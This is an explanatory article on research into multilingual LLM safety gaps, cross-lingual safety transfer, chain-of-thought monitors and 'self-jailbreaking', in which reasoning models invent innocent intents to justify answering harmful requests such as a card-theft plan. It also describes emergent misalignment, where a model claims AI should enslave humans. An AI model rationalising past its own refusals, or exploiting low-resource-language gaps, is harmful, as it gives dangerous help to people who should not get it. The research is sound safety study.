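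The answer is more convincing for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can wait for the facts, while a company has to decide as the requests come in. Vetting by universities would also favour people who already belong to one, and the group admits that companies might accept only a few friendly partners. Nor does a company's promise protect researchers from criminal law. Still, after reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the group still found its scope ambiguous.

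### How large the gap is now

In the leading models, the safety gap between high-resource and low-resource languages has nearly closed for the languages that researchers test most often. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran Deng and colleagues' MultiJail benchmark on 13 more recent models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the low-resource languages. The gap was 2.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model.

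Some models are now less safe in English than in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on 61 combinations of commercial models and settings, and found this pattern in 22. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22% of the time in English and 12% in Bengali. GPT models still tended to do worst in Swahili or Javanese.

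A third test, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), also found lower average safety scores across four languages together than in English alone. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores on both measures, but the other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because English is one of the four languages, these figures somewhat understate the gap between English and the other three. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

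The small gaps are hard to reconcile with the Frontier Model Forum's account from the same summer that safety training rarely happens outside English. English safety training may transfer to other languages better than it did in 2023, or companies may do more safety training in those languages than they report. Some of the protection may also come from guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One covers 119 languages, although developers of guard models rely heavily on machine-translated English data, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

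None of this shows that the weakness Yong found in 2023 is gone. MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which each have at least tens of millions of speakers. Yong's study classified Bengali as mid-resource. The benchmark does not include Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

Tests in West African languages still find large safety gaps, though in cheaper or older models. In *LSR* (2026), which used only 14 requests per language, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave harmful responses 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well in both.

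*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a gap between English and other languages in a small open model too. Llama-3.1-8B received 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. The paper compares this with the 79% reported in 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the improvement. But the 79% was a combined rate for four languages on a different model. The 2023 rates for individual low-resource languages, which ranged from 16% to 53%, are a closer comparison, though they also come from different languages. A machine labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones in Yoruba.

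A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the model did not understand the request, as often happened with Hmong and Guarani in 2023. In the Yoruba study, Aya's rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English because it understood so little Yoruba. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), three of the four open models gave mostly unclear answers in Somali, so their low refusal rates are not evidence of harm. Nearly all of these tests check only whether a model refuses. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that such tests miss a model that quietly accepts a user's dangerous assumption.

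## Experiments on how safety training transfers and fails

Tests of GPT-4 and later chatbots measured how often safeguards fail in different languages, but outsiders who see only a model's answers can't tell why they fail. Yong looked for the reasons in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and retrain. In 2024 he published a first study of what happens inside such a model when safety training in one language does or does not carry over to another, and in his 2025 survey he called for more work on this question.

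### Reducing toxic text in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to avoid toxic text using only English examples, then measured toxicity in 17 languages. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that makes the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The training data were 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation.

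The test used about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Each model continued each prompt 25 times, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the 17 languages.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
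| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The four larger models improved less, very likely because the researchers trained only adapters in them, amounting to under 2% of the parameters. The training also made all six models' text less fluent by an automatic measure, and made the Llama and Aya models' text less varied.

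To find out why English training worked in other languages, the researchers looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron has a "key" vector *k*, which determines what it responds to, and a "value" vector *v*, which determines what it contributes. If *x* is the model's current representation of the text, the neuron's activation is *a* = σ(*k*·*x*), where σ is a fixed function and *a* is large when *k* and *x* match well. The neuron adds *a* times *v* to the representation, which makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

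Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from non-toxic English comments. They then picked the 100 value vectors that best matched what the classifier had learned, and found that 36 of the corresponding neurons were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. The same neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many other languages. One of them promoted fragments of "propaganda", "fraud" and "corrupt" together with the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda.

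When the researchers manually reduced the activity of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, mGPT's average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO training in English also made the neurons less active in every language. This is good evidence that the training spread through neurons the languages share, because the researchers changed the neurons directly and saw toxicity fall. But they did this only in mGPT, the smallest of their models.

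If the effect transfers through shared representations, it should be strongest in languages that the model represents much as it represents English. The researchers checked this with sentence retrieval, a matching test like the one Yong had used on BLOOM. The more often a sentence's closest match in English was its correct translation, the more toxicity fell in that language (a correlation of 0.73). Results were best in Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages, and worst in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. mGPT had been trained on less text in those four than in the other 13. A developer could use this test, which takes little computation, to guess where English training will fall short, though 17 languages, seven of them close relatives of English, are a small basis for a prediction.

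These results seem to conflict with the 2023 finding that GPT-4's refusals often failed in Zulu. One likely reason is that writing less toxic text and refusing harmful requests are different tasks. To write less toxic text, a model mainly has to make certain words and ideas less likely, which neurons shared across languages can do. Refusing requires recognising that a request is harmful, even if every word in it is polite, and then declining to answer. Li and colleagues note the contrast but did not train the same models to refuse, so this explanation is untested.

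The studies also tested different languages. Perspective API supports no low-resource languages, so the study did not cover Zulu or Guarani, and GPT-4's safeguards had also worked much better in high-resource languages. The difference in languages can't be the whole explanation, however, because the Johns Hopkins study of Llama 2 had found limited transfer of refusals even to Chinese.

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model in one language can also weaken its safeguards in others. They reported this in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, the study Yong joined at Meta.

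### Reasoning in other languages

In 2025 Yong turned to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. On his homepage, he describes his current work as understanding how reasoning training generalises to safety and to many languages.

Yong began by studying transfer between languages. Developers train most open reasoning models on English examples, and in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that training carries over to other languages. They used s1, a family of models that other researchers had made by training Alibaba's multilingual model Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 English problems with worked reasoning, mostly in science and maths.

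On school maths problems in 11 languages, the 14-billion-parameter s1 model averaged 81%, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5 when it was given worked examples. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 47% to 57%. Raising the limit on reasoning from 500 to 8,000 tokens increased accuracy outside English by 9.4 points, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained only 1.8.

More reasoning data did not lead to better transfer. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 English and Chinese examples scored 14% in Telugu, while the smaller s1 model scored 58%. Yong and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training wipes out earlier skills. They advise developers who train in English to use few examples.

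The s1 models reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question, but often quoted a phrase from the question and worked out its meaning. The researchers call this "quote-and-think". In a Japanese problem about fibre for a robe, the model considered how a slightly different Japanese wording would have changed the answer. This suggests that it was working from the Japanese rather than translating the problem first.

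The researchers also forced the models to reason in the language of the question. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy changed little in high-resource languages (91.2% to 90.5%) but fell from 80.8% to 73.4% in low-resource ones. Reasoning in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much computing as reasoning in French, probably because the model splits Swahili text into more tokens.

Understanding the question in Swahili seems to have been a bigger obstacle than reasoning in Swahili. The 14-billion-parameter model got 84% of the problems right when it read them in English and had to reason in Swahili, but only 60% when it read them in Swahili and reasoned in English.

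The benefits also faded outside science and maths. On medical questions, s1 scored up to nearly 10% lower than the original Qwen, even in English and French. Longer reasoning also lowered the score on an English-language test about food customs around the world. In his next two studies, Yong examined how reasoning training affects the refusal of harmful requests, another skill that models do not learn from science and maths problems.

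### Predicting unsafe answers

Earlier work had found that reasoning training can make a safe model much more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked whether a monitor could predict from a model's chain of thought whether its final answer would be harmful. This is difficult because a model may write that a request is illegal and that it should not help, then help anyway.

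They compared text-based monitors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it writes. The probe reduces the activations at the end of the chain of thought to 50 numbers and uses a weighted sum of them to predict whether the answer will be safe.

The researchers scored each monitor from 0 to 100 on how well it picked out the safe answers, which were usually the minority. On three sets of harmful requests to a small s1 model, the probe scored between 69 and 74, while the best text-based monitor scored between 52 and 65. In a smaller test of 60 cases, the probe also beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students from Brown. The students who had seen 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none. Interviews suggested the examples had led them to rely on irrelevant cues,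 such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe's advantage was less consistent on two DeepSeek models. It still had the highest main score on both. But on a second measure, which does not depend on the monitor's threshold, a text classifier roughly matched the probe on one model and beat it on the other (61 to 54).

The probe could also make predictions before the model finished reasoning, although it needed about half the chain of thought to be reliable. A developer could use it to stop some harmful answers before the model writes them. Probes trained on complete chains of thought made better early predictions than probes trained for that purpose, which suggests that the outcome is often settled early. Chan and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and do not know what in the activations causes a harmful answer.

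### Self-jailbreaking

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Yong and Bach (2026) looked for a cause in the models' reasoning. They describe models that reason their way out of refusing, even though the user has not tried to trick them. In one example, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model wrote that card theft was a serious crime. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though the user had not said so, and gave a plan. Other models supposed that a request was for a story, or speculated about legal exceptions.

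Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including models from DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia, on 313 harmful requests. The models these were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After reasoning training on harmless subjects such as maths and code, the rate rose to between 60% and 95%. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, which pushes these estimates up. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so much of the failure must have other causes.

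The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the same requests, the models labelled at least 95% as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had written that the request was harmful or illegal before it gave an excuse. Typical phrases such as "maybe the user" did not appear in s1's training data, so the model had not copied them from there.

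To explain the behaviour, the researchers used a small s1 model's activations to measure its readiness to comply and how harmful it "perceived" a request to be. For compliance, they asked the original Qwen model questions such as how to kill a Python process, sometimes with instructions to always help and sometimes with instructions to always decline. The difference in activations gave them a direction for compliance. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way, with instructions that pushed the model to call requests safe or unsafe.

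They then tracked how each sentence of the chain of thought moved the model along the two directions. On average, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers had the model write a different sentence in its place, with no excuse, both measures barely changed. When they pushed the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse, the model refused more often.

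It is less clear how much the excuses affect the final decision. The s1 model was already more compliant than Qwen at the end of the user's request, before it had written any reasoning, so an excuse may partly reflect an existing tendency to comply. But Yong and Bach also cite an earlier finding that reasoning models become much safer when they have to answer without thinking first. They suggest that training makes the model more compliant in general, and the excuses then make a particular request seem less harmful.

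As a remedy, they added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 problems used to train s1. Each example works through a request with reference to AI companies' usage policies. They did the same with a Llama model. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to plain requests and to requests that use jailbreaking tactics.

| Model | Plain, before | Plain, after | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after |
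|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 80.2 | 4.9 | 90.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama-based, 8B | 81.7 | 8.1 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The s1 model's maths and science scores did not fall. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still self-jailbroke in its chain of thought but refused anyway, so self-jailbreaking alone is not enough to produce a harmful answer. Fixing the remaining weakness to jailbreaks probably requires a different kind of example, since training on all 1,000 safety examples gave a similar rate (21.4% for Llama). Yong and Bach suggest including jailbreak attempts in the training.

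Another group described a similar failure in the same month, October 2025, and also called it self-jailbreak. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's harmful answers to it, but they define it more broadly than Yong and Bach do. In more than half of their cases, the model noticed the risk and answered with a warning. In 41% of the cases, or about 38% of all the harmful answers, it reinterpreted the user's intent as innocent. This pattern is the closest to Yong and Bach's, and the 38% is within the range they found.

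*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) provides more evidence that such models keep their safety training in some form. It reports that a method for restoring this training reduced the rate of harmful answers to nearly 0% on two tests in several open reasoning models.

None of these rates applies to the leading commercial models. Chan and colleagues note that companies usually give their reasoning models another round of safety training before release, which many open-source developers skip. The success of the 50 examples suggests that this extra round would remove most of the problem, at least for plain requests. Outsiders cannot check this because running the probe and measuring compliance both require access to the models' activations, which they don't have. For the same reason, the neuron evidence from mGPT cannot explain why GPT-4 failed in Zulu.

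Yong and Bach also worked mainly in English. They do not know whether self-jailbreaking is more common in other languages or whether 50 English safety examples would protect a model that receives a request in Swahili.

### Jailbroken and misaligned models

Yong had written about a related distinction in a blog post on 20 June 2025, *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* (Yong, 2025). Other researchers had trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment, a term that was still new when Yong explained it in his post.

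Yong argues that emergent misalignment differs from jailbreaking in what researchers measure. A jailbroken model answers harmful requests that it should refuse, and even harmless training can cause this. A misaligned model may give a harmful reply to an innocent message such as "hey I feel bored", and researchers also test whether it lies or seeks power. The two problems do not always occur together. In the original experiments, models trained on insecure code refused harmful requests more often than jailbroken models did, but were less safe in other ways. Models with only half a billion parameters also show emergent misalignment, so "emergent" does not mean here, as it often does in AI research, that the behaviour appears only in large models.

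By this standard, self-jailbreaking counts as jailbreaking. The training was harmless, and Yong and Bach tested only harmful requests. Yet in the ICLR paper they present it as a new and "more concerning" form of emergent misalignment, because it arises from ordinary efforts to improve reasoning. The concern is reasonable, but they use the term more loosely than Yong does in the essay. To justify it, they would have to show that the same models also behave badly in response to harmless requests.

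In the essay, Yong wondered whether some harmless data could cause emergent misalignment in the full sense. He also pointed out that the main tests were very small, with 56 prompts in one study and 44 in another. A later LessWrong forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, is relevant to both points. Its authors trained a small Qwen model on several harmless, real-world datasets, and the usual test indicated emergent misalignment. After reading the answers themselves, they concluded that the test had overcounted it by including other kinds of bad answers.
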